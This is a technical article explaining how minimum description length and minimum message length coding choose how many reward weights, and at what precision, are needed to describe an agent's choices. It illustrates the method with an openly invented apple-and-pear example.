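# Crude two-part and refined minimum description length for coding reward parameters

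## Describing behaviour with a reward function: codes, choice rules and an example

The minimum description length (MDL) principle is a method of statistical inference that selects the explanation of a data set that allows the shortest complete description of the data. The description includes both the explanation and whatever details of the data it doesn't determine, so a more elaborate explanation is selected only if it shortens the rest of the description by more than the length it adds. Jorma Rissanen introduced the principle in 1978, and statisticians use it mainly to decide how many parameters a model should have.

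A reward function, which gives each option a number for how much the agent values it, can explain a record of choices. Inverse reinforcement learning in machine learning and dynamic discrete choice in econometrics both infer such functions from behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and find in each the same difficulty that several reward functions can account for the same behaviour. We can use a description-length criterion to choose among them, taking the reward function that lets us write down the behaviour in the fewest bits. But a reward function contains real numbers, which can have any number of digits, and the way we code those digits can change which reward function we choose.

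### Probabilities as code lengths

A code is a table that assigns a string of 0s and 1s to every possible message. *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2004) gives an example in which a becomes 0, b becomes 10 and c becomes 11. No codeword is the beginning of another, so a receiver can read 01011 from the left and recover a, b, c without commas. If the codeword for c were 01 instead, 010 could mean either a followed by b or c followed by a. Codes in which no codeword begins another are called prefix codes, and MDL uses only these.

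The three codewords have lengths of 1, 2 and 2 bits. Raising one half to each of these powers gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which add up to one, as probabilities do. The match holds in general. For any prefix code, the sum of 2^(−length) over all messages is at most one (the Kraft inequality). In the other direction, for any probability distribution P there is a prefix code that gives message x a length of −log2 P(x) bits, rounded up. Choosing a code and choosing a probability distribution therefore amount to the same thing, and one can write

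L(x) = −log2 P(x),

where L is the code length. Probable messages get short codewords and improbable ones get long codewords.

If the symbols occur with frequencies 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the example code needs 1.5 bits per symbol on average, and no other prefix code does better. If all three symbols are equally common, the same code averages 1.67 bits against an ideal of 1.58, because a code that doesn't match the source always uses more bits on average than the ideal.

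Ideal code lengths are usually fractional, but a message must contain a whole number of bits. Coding a whole sequence at once requires rounding up only once, which adds at most one bit to the entire record. MDL authors omit the rounding because, as Grünwald stresses, they only compare lengths and never send anything.

The code must be fixed before anyone sees the data, because afterwards it is always possible to invent a code in which the observed record has the codeword 1. With a code fixed in advance, at most one in 2^k binary records of a given length can be compressed by more than k bits. For 20 bits, that is less than one in a million. Luck rarely produces large savings, so MDL treats them as evidence of a regularity.

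### Choice rules

In this invented example, an agent chooses between an apple and a pear 40 times, 20 in the morning and 20 in the evening. It picks the apple 17 times in the morning and 11 times in the evening. The figures below are calculated from the formulas. The receiver already knows which choices were made in the morning, so the message only has to convey the fruit. At one bit per choice, the literal record takes 40 bits.

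The statement "an apple is worth more to this agent than a pear" does not assign a probability to any such record, so it does not define a code. Assuming that the agent always takes the better option would supply those probabilities, but every pear would then have probability zero, and a record with 12 pears would have infinite code length. Rawat and Rust call the general problem "statistical degeneracy". An optimal policy normally prescribes one action in each situation, while people in the same situation make different choices.

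What is missing is a rule that turns rewards into choice probabilities. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, call it the "model of behavior" and treat it as part of the statement of the problem, since an inference method has to invert exactly this relationship. The most common choice is softmax, under which the agent picks each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. With two options only the difference between their rewards matters. Write w for the reward of an apple minus the reward of a pear. Then

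P(apple) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w)).

At w = 0 the agent is indifferent and picks apples half the time. At w = 0.85 it picks them 70% of the time. As w grows, the probability approaches one without reaching it, so every record has a finite code length under every finite w.

Econometricians and machine-learning researchers arrive at this formula from different assumptions. In discrete choice models, as Rawat and Rust explain, the agent always takes its best option, but its reward includes momentary preference shocks that the observer cannot see. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the choices look like softmax to the observer. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers usually assume that the agent gains from randomness itself, through an added term for the entropy of its policy. Both versions contain a noise scale, which is set to one in the formula above.

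When a choice has later consequences, the exponent contains the action's long-run value, not only its immediate reward, and versions of softmax in the literature compute that value differently. The fruit example avoids this complication. When future rewards have no weight, the soft-optimal agent in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) reduces to the classical static logit model, which for two options is the formula for P(apple).

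Under a cruder rule, the agent takes the best action except with probability epsilon, when it takes one of the others at random. Rawat and Rust describe this rule as a way to make a learning algorithm explore, but it can model error equally well. The size of w has no effect under this rule, because the sign alone determines which fruit is best.

The error rule and softmax give different results on the fruit data. Suppose the error rule uses one value of epsilon all day. The agent chose the apple more often than not in the morning and, narrowly, in the evening, so the best description makes the apple the better fruit throughout, with epsilon at 12/40 = 0.3. The record then takes 35.25 bits. Allowing a separate reward for the evening saves nothing, because it would still favour the apple. Under softmax, a separate evening reward does shorten the record, as the next part works out. Giving the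 error rule a separate epsilon for each time of day would achieve the same saving, but the extra parameter would describe the agent's carelessness rather than its tastes.

The choice rule must be settled before asking about reward parameters, and it cannot be determined from behaviour alone. Suppose one agent prefers apples by 0.85 and chooses by a given formula, while another prefers pears by 0.85 and chooses by the same formula with the sign reversed, so that it favours the option it values less. Both choose apples and pears with exactly the same probabilities. According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), which credits the result to Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), many pairs of a reward and a planner (the procedure that turns a reward into actions) can explain the same behaviour, and a preference for simplicity is in general not enough to recover what the agent wants. Any description-length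 criterion can therefore only find a compact description of the behaviour relative to a choice rule, and if the rule is wrong, the reward may be wrong too.

Choice rules can still be compared by code length. *A shift in strategy or "error"?* (Davis-Stober and Brown, 2011) does something close to this for human decision strategies, pairing each strategy with several accounts of how errors arise and selecting the strategy and error account together. But each pair is already a complete probability model before the comparison starts. The calculations below use softmax.

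### One weight or two

Two reward families are candidates for describing the fruit data. A reward family is a set of reward functions with the same form but different weights. The one-weight family uses the same w all day. The two-weight family uses one w for the morning and another for the evening, so it can describe an agent whose preference for apples weakens by evening.

The best-fitting weight makes the record most probable, which happens when P(apple) equals the observed share of apples. Solving the softmax formula for w then gives the natural logarithm of the ratio of apples to pears. This is ln(28/12) = 0.85 for the whole day, ln(17/3) = 1.73 for the morning and ln(11/9) = 0.20 for the evening.

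At w = 0.85, each apple takes −log2 0.7 = 0.51 bits to encode and each pear takes −log2 0.3 = 1.74 bits. With 28 apples and 12 pears, the total is 35.25 bits. The same calculation with separate weights gives 32.05 bits.

| Reward | Best-fit weights | Morning, bits | Evening, bits | Total, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | w = 0 | 20.00 | 20.00 | 40.00 |
| One weight | 0.85 | 13.96 | 21.29 | 35.25 |
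| Two weights | 1.73 and 0.20 | 12.20 | 19.86 | 32.05 |

(The last row adds up exactly before rounding.) The single weight predicts too few apples in the morning and too many in the evening. For the evening it needs 21.29 bits, more than the 20 needed under indifference. Adding a second weight saves 1.76 bits in the morning and 1.44 in the evening, 3.2 in all, so the record is about nine times as likely under the best pair of weights as under the best single weight.

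That comparison favours the two-weight family, though. The one-weight family is the special case where both weights are equal, so the two-weight family can never fit worse. It would fit better almost every time, even for an agent with constant tastes, because the agent would seldom choose exactly as many apples in 20 mornings as in 20 evenings.

The figures of 35.25 and 32.05 bits are also not the lengths of messages that anyone could read, because the sender picked the weights after looking at the choices. A receiver who does not know whether the sender used 0.85 or some other value cannot tell which code the bits belong to. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) state in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that a family of distributions, unlike a single distribution, does not determine a code.

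### The two-part sum

The simplest remedy is to tell the receiver the reward first. The message then has two parts, and its length is

L(reward) + L(behaviour given reward).

The sender picks the reward function that minimises the total length of the two parts. An extra weight lengthens the first part and, if it captures a real pattern in the behaviour, shortens the second. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) describes this two-part code as the most common form of MDL.

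The choice rule, softmax, turns a reward into a distribution over records, so the second term is the code length −log2 of the probability of the observed record. Grünwald argues that no other length is reasonable. By the correspondence between codes and probabilities, using different lengths for the data under a hypothesis H would amount to using another distribution, H′. If H′ were the true source of the data, the method could keep selecting H however much data came in, and a method that fails in such a simple case should not be trusted in harder ones.

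No comparable argument fixes the first term, the code length of the reward function. A reward function does not come with a probability attached, so its code length depends on the table of codewords the two sides agreed on. Suppose their table gives 1 bit to "0.85 all day" and 5 bits to "1.73 in the morning, 0.20 in the evening". The totals are then 36.25 and 37.05 bits, so the single weight has the shorter total. If the two codewords are exchanged, the totals become 40.25 and 33.05 bits, and the pair of weights has the shorter total. Both tables are valid prefix codes that could have been agreed before the first apple, and the behaviour is the same in each case.

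Grünwald reports that, for a wide range of models, minimizing the two-part sum eventually selects the true source with almost any code for the hypotheses, as long as the code does not change with the amount of data and the true source is among the candidates and has a finite code length. The differences between code tables are a fixed number of bits, while the extra bits needed under a wrong description keep growing with the data. But this can take a lot of data, and the theorem does not help with a record of 40 choices, where the whole dispute is about 3.2 bits. Records this small are common in reward inference because demonstrations are often few.

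Giving every weight the same code length does not avoid the arbitrariness, because a continuous weight has infinitely many possible values and equal-length codewords for all of them would have to be infinitely long. Roos notes in *Minimum Description Length Principle* that the sender must therefore round the parameters to a grid to make their code length finite, which raises the question of how fine the grid should be.

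### Crude and refined MDL

Grünwald uses the term crude MDL for the procedure described so far, which chooses the hypothesis with the shortest two-part message but has no fixed rule for coding the hypotheses. He objects that the description of a given hypothesis can be very long under one code and quite short under another, as the swapped codewords illustrate, so the procedure is "in danger of becoming arbitrary". In his view, it lacks a principle for designing the first part of the message.

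Refined MDL drops the first part, which names a particular reward function. Instead, the sender and receiver agree on a single code for each family. This code has to be universal, meaning that it gives a short length to any record that some member of the family fits well. Its length cannot match the best member's on every record, but it can stay close. Refined MDL then selects the family whose universal code gives the shortest length. Its initial result is therefore a family, here "one weight" or "two weights", whereas crude MDL returns one reward function with definite weights.

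Grünwald introduced the term "crude" for teaching, and he acknowledges in a note that it is a little unfair to the early literature, because Rissanen's first papers already contained principles for designing codes. He is criticising the applied work that followed, in which authors used whatever code seemed sensible, and his examples include a 1996 publication of his own.

MDL moved from crude two-part codes to refined ones over about two decades. Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, counted the digits needed to write down an observed time series and showed that minimizing the count yields estimates of both a model's structure and its real-valued parameters. According to Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, that paper gave MDL its name and introduced the two-part code for parametric models. In *A Universal Prior for Integers and Estimation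 by Minimum Description Length*, Rissanen (1983) truncated each real parameter, divided it by its precision to get an integer, coded the integer with an all-purpose distribution over the integers, and chose the precision that minimized the total code length. Grünwald objects that these early designs require a cumbersome division of the parameter space into cells, which nobody can carry out for some models.

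The central code in refined MDL, the normalized maximum likelihood (NML) code, came from work on data compression. In *Universal Sequential Coding of Single Messages*, Shtar'kov (1987) analysed redundancy message by message and proposed this coding method, whose redundancy has the same bound for every message, whatever the unknown statistics of the source. The NML code divides the best-fit probability of the data by the sum of best-fit probabilities over all possible data.

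Nine years later, Rissanen (1996) was the first to connect the maximum-likelihood code with MDL. In *Fisher information and stochastic complexity*, he derived a shorter code length by removing a redundancy in the earlier two-part codes, and found that the maximum-likelihood code gives the same length. In the fruit example, the redundancy arises because a two-part code has a separate message for the same 40 choices under every reward in the table. The sender only uses the shortest of these messages, so the rest waste codewords.

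Both approaches use the same threshold of 3.2 bits to decide whether to include the second fruit weight. In a two-part code, the pair of weights is preferred if stating it takes less than 3.2 bits more than stating the single weight. In refined MDL, the two-weight family is preferred if its parametric complexity, which measures how many different records a family can fit, exceeds that of the one-weight family by less than 3.2 bits. The threshold is hard to meet with a two-part code because 3.2 bits can distinguish only about nine values, whereas writing a weight between −5 and 5 to two decimal places takes about ten bits.

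## How precisely to state reward weights in a two-part code

In a two-part code, a coarse grid of reward weights keeps the codewords for the weights short, but the nearest weight on the grid may be some distance from the best fit, which makes the choices take more bits to encode. A finer grid brings the choices close to their minimum length but requires more bits to state the weight. The best grid spacing depends on how many choices there are. In the fruit example, the spacing also determines whether one weight or two gives the shorter message.

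### Cutting the range into cells

Before the agent makes any choices, the sender and receiver agree on a range of values for a weight and a number of bits, d. They divide the range into 2^d numbered cells of equal width. After seeing the choices, the sender sends the number of the cell that contains the best-fitting value, which takes d bits. Sender and receiver both use the cell's midpoint as the weight, and the sender encodes the choices with the code for that midpoint. A family with k weights needs k cell numbers, or k·d bits.

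A reward weight can be any real number, but under softmax each weight corresponds to one value of P(apple) between 0 and 1. The grid below therefore divides the range of P(apple) into cells. A grid on the weight itself would have different cells and could give different totals. Using the midpoint of each cell keeps the stated probability away from 0 and 1, so no record has an infinite code length.

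With d = 2 there are four cells, each 0.25 wide, with midpoints 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. These correspond to weights of −1.95, −0.51, 0.51 and 1.95. The agent picked apples 70% of the time, which falls in the third cell, so the sender transmits the two bits 10 and both sides use 0.625. Each apple takes 0.68 bits and each pear 1.42. The 40 choices take 35.97 bits, 0.71 more than at the best fit, and the whole message takes 37.97.

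For the two-weight family, the sender transmits 11 for the morning (85% apples, rounded to 0.875) and 10 for the evening (55%, rounded to 0.625). The choices take 32.47 bits and the cell numbers take 4, for a total of 36.47. The sender must also tell the receiver which family it is using, which the survey *Schwarz, Wallace, and Rissanen* (Lanterman, 2000) treats as a separate part of the message. Identifying either of the two families takes one bit, so the totals leave it out without affecting the comparison.

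### The fruit example at different precisions

The following totals are arithmetic on the invented fruit record, not published results. All lengths are in bits.

| Bits per weight (d) | One weight: choices | One weight: total | Two weights: choices | Two weights: total | Shorter message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.62 | 36.62 | 35.62 | 37.62 | One weight |
| 2 | 35.97 | 37.97 | 32.47 | 36.47 | Two weights |
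| 3 | 35.27 | 38.27 | 32.20 | 38.20 | Two weights |
| 4 | 35.30 | 39.30 | 32.08 | 40.08 | One weight |
| 32 | 35.25 | 67.25 | 32.05 | 96.05 | One weight |

The selected family changes twice as the grid gets finer. At d = 1 the only values are 0.25 and 0.75. The morning weight of 0.85 and the evening weight of 0.55 both round to 0.75, so the two-weight message uses an extra bit to describe an agent with constant tastes. At d = 2 the weights round to different values, and the second weight takes 2 bits to state but shortens the encoding of the choices by 3.50 bits.

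The second change happens because the second weight takes more bits to state as d rises, but can save at most 3.2 bits at full precision. At d = 3 it saves 3.07 bits and takes 3 to state, so the two-weight family gives a shorter total code by only 0.07 bits. At d = 4 it saves 3.22 bits but takes 4 to state. At d = 32, a common size for storing a real number in a computer, it still saves 3.2 bits but takes 32 to state, and would shorten the total code only if the record were of the same kind but much longer.

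The message for the indifferent agent from the earlier comparison includes no weight and takes 40 bits. The one-weight message takes 40.25 bits at d = 5, so from d = 5 onwards the indifferent agent's message is the shortest of the three. Someone who stored rewards as 32-bit numbers and compared the message lengths would conclude that the agent has no preference between apples and pears.

A finer grid also does not always reduce rounding error. The one-weight family encodes the choices slightly better at d = 3 than at d = 4 because 0.7 lies nearer to a midpoint of the coarser grid. The number of cells need not be a power of two. With three cells, the midpoints are 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, and the totals are 39.97 bits for one weight and 35.40 for two. This 4.57-bit advantage for two weights is much larger than at any precision in the table, although the cells are only slightly wider than at d = 2.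 It arises because the evening's 0.55 is close to a midpoint, while the day's 0.7 is far from one.

### Choosing the precision after seeing the data

The shortest message in the table is the two-weight message at d = 2. A sender who picks that row after trying them all must also tell the receiver d, because the receiver can't read the message without it. If the message starts with 1110 and the sender used two bits per weight, a receiver who assumes one bit will read too few digits as cell numbers and decode the rest with the wrong code.

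The Kraft inequality also shows that the sender has to state d. The code for each fixed d satisfies the inequality with equality. Taking the shortest of four such codes for each record, without saying which, would violate it, so no prefix code can have those lengths. The sender and receiver must therefore agree beforehand on codewords for d.

This adds another arbitrary choice. If d can be 1, 2, 3 or 4 and each value has a two-bit codeword, the best one-weight message takes 38.62 bits and the best two-weight message takes 38.47, so the two-weight family still gives the shorter message. If the codewords for d are instead 0, 10, 110 and 1110, coarser grids have shorter codewords. The best totals are then 37.62 bits for one weight, at d = 1, and 38.47 for two, at d = 2, so the one-weight family gives the shorter message.

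The sender does not have to send d if the receiver can calculate it from something already known, such as the number of choices. But the reward code then depends on the amount of data, and the guarantee that a two-part code eventually finds the true source requires a reward code that stays the same as the data grows. Grünwald shows what can go wrong without that requirement. For each sample size, one could design a code that contains exactly one hypothesis for each possible record, which predicts every symbol in that record with certainty. If all the codewords had the same length, the method would always select the hypothesis that reproduces the data exactly, however much data there was. A grid that gets steadily finer is much less dangerous, but it needs a separate justification.

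### The best spacing

That justification comes from weighing the bits needed to state a cell against the average number of extra bits that rounding adds to the data's code. The calculation needs the Fisher information, written I, which measures how sharply the probability of the data changes with a parameter. The notes *Fisher Information*, based on talks by the computer scientist Chris Wallace, illustrate the idea with a coin. One head in three tosses and 100 heads in 300 tosses suggest the same bias, but the longer record gives much more information about it and so justifies stating the bias more precisely.

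Let θ be the best-fitting value of the parameter, n the number of choices, I the Fisher information per choice and δ the width of a cell. It is convenient to measure code length in nats, which use natural logarithms; one nat is 1.44 bits. If the sender states θ + t instead of θ, then for small t the code length of the choices is

−ln P(choices | θ + t) ≈ −ln P(choices | θ) + n·I·t²/2.

The code length has no linear term in the rounding error t because its slope is zero at its minimum, θ. If the best fit is equally likely to lie anywhere in its cell, t is uniformly distributed between −δ/2 and δ/2, and the average of t² is δ²/12. Rounding therefore adds n·I·δ²/24 nats to the code length on average.

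The number of cells is the range divided by δ, so stating one of them takes ln(range/δ) nats. The part of the message that depends on the spacing is

ln(range/δ) + n·I·δ²/24.

Its derivative with respect to δ is −1/δ + n·I·δ/12. Setting this to zero gives

δ = sqrt(12/(n·I)).

The cells should be narrower when the sample is larger or the choices are more informative. At the best spacing, rounding always adds half a nat, or 0.72 bits, per parameter to the message length. A sender who loses much less than that to rounding is using too many bits to state the parameter.

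For a probability p, the Fisher information per choice is 1/(p(1 − p)). At p = 0.7 and n = 40, the best spacing is 0.25, which gives four cells and d = 2. Each weight in the two-weight family is estimated from only 20 choices, so its cells should be wider, at 0.28 for the morning and 0.39 for the evening. Using the same d for both families, as in the table, slightly penalises the family with more weights.

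The shortest one-weight message in the table is nevertheless at d = 1, not d = 2. The formula averages over all positions within a cell, which for two cells gives a rounding loss of about 2.9 bits. The fruit record loses only 0.37 bits because 0.7 happens to be close to 0.75. If the agent had picked 24 apples instead of 28, the loss on the same grid would have been 3.1 bits. The sender cannot count on such a close match when agreeing on the grid.

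### Half a logarithm per parameter

At the best spacing, the total cost of a parameter, including rounding, is

ln(range) + (1/2) ln n + (1/2) ln(I/12) + 1/2 nats.

Only the second term grows with the number of choices, n. Each parameter therefore takes (1/2) log2 n bits plus a constant. Quadrupling the number of choices halves the best spacing and adds one bit to the cell number.

Roos credits this result to Rissanen, who showed that for a family with k parameters the best grid has a spacing of order 1/√n in each direction. The total code length is then the best-fit code length plus (k/2) log2 n plus a bounded term. Rissanen later proved that, for nearly all sources in the family, no universal code can improve on the leading terms. These terms match the Bayesian information criterion, a popular model selection formula that Schwarz derived in a different way in 1978.

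A spacing of 1/√n is coarser than the spacing between the possible best-fitting values. With 40 choices, the agent can pick anything from 0 to 40 apples, so the best-fitting P(apple) has 41 possible values, spaced 1/40 apart. Grünwald considers a code that gives each of these values its own codeword. This code has no rounding loss and wastes no codewords on values that could never be the best fit, but it still has too many codewords, because neighbouring values describe the data almost equally well. In the fruit example, stating the exact share of apples for the whole day takes 5.36 bits, and stating the two separate shares takes 8.78 bits. The total message lengths are 40.61 and 40.84 bits, both longer than the literal record.

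The (k/2) log2 n formula is often used without the constant. For the fruit record it adds 2.66 bits to the one-weight family and 5.32 to the two-weight family, for totals of 37.91 and 37.37, which favours two weights by 0.54 bits. However, each of the two weights depends on only 20 choices, and using n = 20 for each lowers the two-weight total to 36.37. Both are legitimate uses of a formula that ignores constants, but they differ by 1 bit. Grunwald (2000), in *Model Selection Based on Minimum Description Length*, advises treating the formula as a first approximation that works well only with a lot of data, because the missing constant can be very large.

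### Rissanen's rules and minimum message length

The derivation above used the average rounding loss. According to Lanterman, Rissanen also did this in 1978, following a method that Wallace and Boulton had published ten years earlier. Averaging requires an assumption about where in its cell the best fit is likely to lie. It also determines only the width of the cells, so the user still has to supply a range or some other way of assigning codewords to them.

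In 1983 Rissanen changed both parts of the rule. He first replaced the average loss with the worst loss, which occurs when the best fit lies on the edge of a cell, at a distance of δ/2 from the midpoint. The loss is then n·I·δ²/8 nats, and the best spacing becomes

δ = 2/sqrt(n·I).

These cells are narrower than the average-loss cells by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. For the single fruit weight, the spacing falls from 0.25 to 0.14, which gives about seven cells. Rounding never loses more than half a nat with the narrower cells, compared with up to one and a half nats with the wider ones, but the message is about 0.3 bits longer on average. Rissanen preferred the worst case because it needs no assumption about how rounding errors are distributed.

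For the fruit record, the average-loss rule puts the single weight at d = 2, where using two weights makes the code 1.50 bits shorter. The worst-case rule puts it closest to d = 3, where the difference is almost zero.

Rissanen's other change in 1983, the all-purpose code for integers, removed the need for a range. To name the integer m that results from dividing a parameter by its precision, the code uses

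log2 m + log2 log2 m + log2 log2 log2 m + …

bits, keeping only the positive terms, plus a constant of about 1.52 bits. The number 1 takes 1.52 bits, 5 takes 5.34 and 100 takes 12.88. Parameters far from zero are expensive, but none is impossible. With several parameters, Rissanen numbered the cells in a spiral that starts at the origin and moves outwards.

This code needs an origin, though not a user-supplied range or prior. Lanterman considers it most natural when setting a parameter to zero turns the family into a simpler one, because zero is then an obvious starting point. In the fruit example, the agent has constant tastes when the difference between the morning and evening weights is zero, but setting the evening weight alone to zero does not simplify the family in this way. Coding the morning weight and the difference therefore suits Rissanen's scheme better than coding the two weights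 separately, although both pairs describe the same family. The user must choose which pair to code and add a sign bit for any weight that can be negative.

Wallace and Boulton began the work on minimum message length (MML) in 1968. *Estimation and Inference by Compact Coding* (Wallace and Freeman, 1987) again uses a two-part message, but the codeword for a cell comes from a prior, a probability distribution over parameter values that the user specifies before seeing the data. If the prior density at θ is h(θ), a cell of width δ has probability of about h(θ)·δ and takes −ln(h(θ)·δ) nats to state. An equal-length grid is the special case of a uniform prior over the range.

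The average-loss argument gives the same spacing as before, but the receiver still cannot calculate it, because it depends on the curvature of the code length and therefore on the observed data. As Lanterman describes, the sender could transmit the spacing, but the spacing is itself a real number that needs rounding to some precision, which the sender would also have to transmit, and so on. Wallace and Freeman argue that the effect is small. They also avoid the problem by using the expected Fisher information, which averages the curvature over all the data sets that a given parameter value could produce. This average depends only on the parameter, so the sender and receiver can agree beforehand on cells whose width varies along the parameter's range.

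With n·I as the information in the whole sample, the message length in nats for one parameter is

−ln h(θ) − ln P(choices | θ) + (1/2) ln(n·I) − (1/2) ln 12 + 1/2.

The MML estimate is the θ that minimises this sum, so it need not be the best-fitting value. For the fruit record with a uniform prior on P(apple), minimising the sum is equivalent to adding half an apple and half a pear to the counts. The morning share falls from 0.85 to 0.83, and the morning weight from 1.73 to 1.61. Rissanen usually kept the best-fitting values and used the code only to decide how many parameters to include. Lanterman relates this to a difference in purpose. Rissanen coded parameter values to select a model, while Wallace considered the coded values important in their own right. Someone who wants to know what an agent values, not just how many weights its reward needs, has a purpose closer to Wallace's.

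For the fruit record, the formula gives 37.96 bits with one weight and 36.69 with two, treating the two weights separately. Wallace and Freeman used hexagonal cells in two dimensions because they have a smaller average rounding loss than squares, but here they would save only another 0.06 bits. The best cell shape in high dimensions is unknown.

Under the uniform prior, the two-weight family gives a code 1.27 bits shorter than the single-weight family does. A prior more than about 2.4 times less dense at the chosen pair of weights would reverse this result if the prior for the single weight stayed the same. Wallace and Freeman accept this dependence, holding that "prior information always exists" and that users should think about what it is. Roos calls this the fundamental difference between MML and MDL, since MML is Bayesian and MDL is not.

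Even this formula is an approximation. *Asymptotic theory and first-order bias of the Wallace–Freeman estimator* points out that writing a message length as the sum of two parts does not by itself define a code.

That 2026 paper adds that a complete code must also specify which parameter values the sender may state and which data sets go with each value. Strict MML does this by dividing up the possible data sets. For the one-weight family, it would sort the 41 possible apple counts into groups and give each group one weight, choosing the groups and weights that make the expected message shortest. Lanterman reports that the resulting estimates jump as the data change and are generally too hard to compute. Wallace and Freeman's formula replaces the division with a local calculation around one parameter value. That calculation assumes narrow cells, so it is less reliable for the two fruit weights,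 whose cells each cover more than a quarter of the range.

### How precisely behaviour determines a weight

The best spacing δ gives an average squared rounding error of δ²/12 = 1/(n·I), which is also the usual large-sample variance of a best-fitting parameter. The rounding error is therefore about as large as the estimate's sampling error, and a finer grid would mostly record sampling noise.

The standard error is about 0.07 for P(apple) and about 0.35 for the single fruit weight. The second decimal in w = 0.85 therefore contains almost no information about the agent, and even the first is doubtful.

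Reward functions in inverse reinforcement learning usually have more weights than this, and the agent's choices affect its later situations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) analyse how quickly estimates improve in that setting in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their rewards are linear, meaning weighted sums of known features such as distance travelled or fuel used. The agent follows a softmax policy based on long-run value, and the data are n independent trajectories, each a complete sequence of situations and actions.

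They measure the error in the weights with the Hessian of the loss, the matrix of its second derivatives, so an error counts more the more it would change the predicted behaviour. The squared error measured this way falls in proportion to 1/n with high probability, once n is large enough. When the model is correct, the environment is deterministic and the noise scale is one, the Hessian is the Fisher information per trajectory, and the squared error for k weights averages k/n in large samples.

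Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a nearly matching lower bound for a correct model and a deterministic environment. For any estimator, there are weights arbitrarily close to any given starting point for which the squared error is at least a constant times k/n, with probability at least one half. A better algorithm therefore can't extract many more digits from the same demonstrations.

If the squared error falls as 1/n, the error falls as 1/√n. The number of useful bits per weight therefore grows as (1/2) log2 n, the same rate as in Rissanen's result. Four times as many demonstrations add one useful bit per weight, and a hundred times as many add one decimal digit. Earlier analyses of inverse reinforcement learning guaranteed only that the excess loss falls as 1/√n. Since the excess loss is roughly proportional to the squared error near the best fit, those guarantees would have justified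 only half as many bits.

The rate does not specify the constant, which can matter a great deal in practice. In a random environment, the error can be larger than the k/n rate implies. If no reward in the family reproduces the agent's behaviour, the estimates converge on the weights that come closest. Extra digits then specify this best approximation more precisely but do not bring it closer to the agent's actual reward.

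The Hessian also shows that different combinations of weights need different precision. If the demonstrations rarely involve a trade-off between two features, the loss is almost flat along the corresponding direction, and the cells should be wide there. Giving every weight the same number of decimals does not account for this difference. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume that the loss curves in every direction, and they show that moving the weights along a completely flat direction leaves the distribution of trajectories unchanged. The Fisher information in such a direction is zero and the best spacing is infinite, so stating a position along it lengthens the code without improving the fit.

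## Choosing the scale and removing redundant reward parameters

So far, the grids in the fruit example have divided the range of P(apple). Someone who wants to report a reward would more naturally divide the range of the weight w, because w is the number in the reward function. On the fruit record, the two kinds of grid select different families.

### Three bits on different scales

With three bits per weight on the P(apple) grid, the two-weight message is 0.07 bits shorter than the one-weight message. If the sender and receiver instead divide the range of w from −8 to 8 into eight equal cells, the midpoints are ±1, ±3, ±5 and ±7. The best-fitting weights of 0.85, 1.73 and 0.20 all lie between 0 and 2, so the sender rounds them all to 1. The two-weight message then contains the same cell number twice, which makes it three bits longer than the one-weight message.

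These totals are again arithmetic on the invented record:

| Eight-cell grid | Day, morning and evening w after rounding | One weight, bits | Two weights, bits | Shorter message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(apple) from 0 to 1 | 0.79, 1.47, 0.25 | 38.27 | 38.20 | Two weights, by 0.07 |
| w from −8 to 8 | 1, 1, 1 | 38.39 | 41.39 | One weight, by 3.00 |
| w from −4 to 4 | 0.5, 1.5, 0.5 | 39.01 | 38.47 | Two weights, by 0.54 |

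The scales differ because the softmax curve is steep near w = 0 and almost flat further out. The cell from 0 to 2 covers values of P(apple) from 0.50 to 0.88, while the cell from 6 to 8 covers only 0.9975 to 0.9997. Half the cells on the wider w grid are for agents who pick their less preferred fruit less than 2% of the time, and such agents are hard to tell apart from only 20 choices. Finer cells don't help the second weight on this grid. At four bits the totals are 40.01 and 40.47, and the gap widens with more bits.

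Halving the range to −4 to 4 reverses the result, as the last row shows. Changing the units also reverses it, even though the agent stays the same. If the two sides set the noise scale to 2 instead of 1, so that P(apple) = 1/(1 + exp(−w/2)), the same behaviour needs weights twice as large, and the grid from −8 to 8 gives the totals in the last row.

An even grid is equivalent to a uniform prior on the quantity it divides, and a prior that is uniform on P(apple) isn't uniform on w. At w = 0 it is four times as dense as a uniform prior on w from −8 to 8. Choosing the precision well doesn't remove this difference. With a uniform prior on P(apple), Wallace and Freeman's formula gave a length 1.27 bits shorter for two weights than for one. With a uniform prior on w from −8 to 8, the lengths are practically tied, at 39.71 bits for one weight and 39.70 for two. The formula gives the same length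 in either unit if the user converts the prior along with the parameter, so the whole change comes from which quantity the user gives a uniform prior.

### A separate reward for each fruit

The weight w is the difference between two rewards. A sender could instead state separate rewards for the apple and the pear, but one of these parameters would be redundant, because adding 5 to both rewards leaves every choice probability unchanged. The one-weight family would then have two parameters and the two-weight family would have four. Stating the extra context would take twice as many bits, but would save no more bits in encoding the choices than before.

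With (1/2) log2 40 bits per parameter, the one-weight total rises from 37.91 to 40.57 bits and the two-weight total from 37.37 to 42.70. The formula now favours one weight by 2.12 bits, whereas before it favoured two by 0.54. Both messages are longer than the literal record, which takes 40 bits.

Coding both rewards wastes codewords. Suppose each fruit's reward can take eight evenly spaced values, so a pair of rewards takes 6 bits. The 64 pairs contain only 15 distinct differences. Eight pairs describe an indifferent agent, and seven describe an agent that values the apple one step more than the pear. The sender needs only one codeword from each group. If the sender and receiver merged the duplicates and gave each difference the combined probability of its pairs, describing the indifferent agent would take 3 bits, and describing the agent with the one-step preference would take 3.19.

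### Potential shaping

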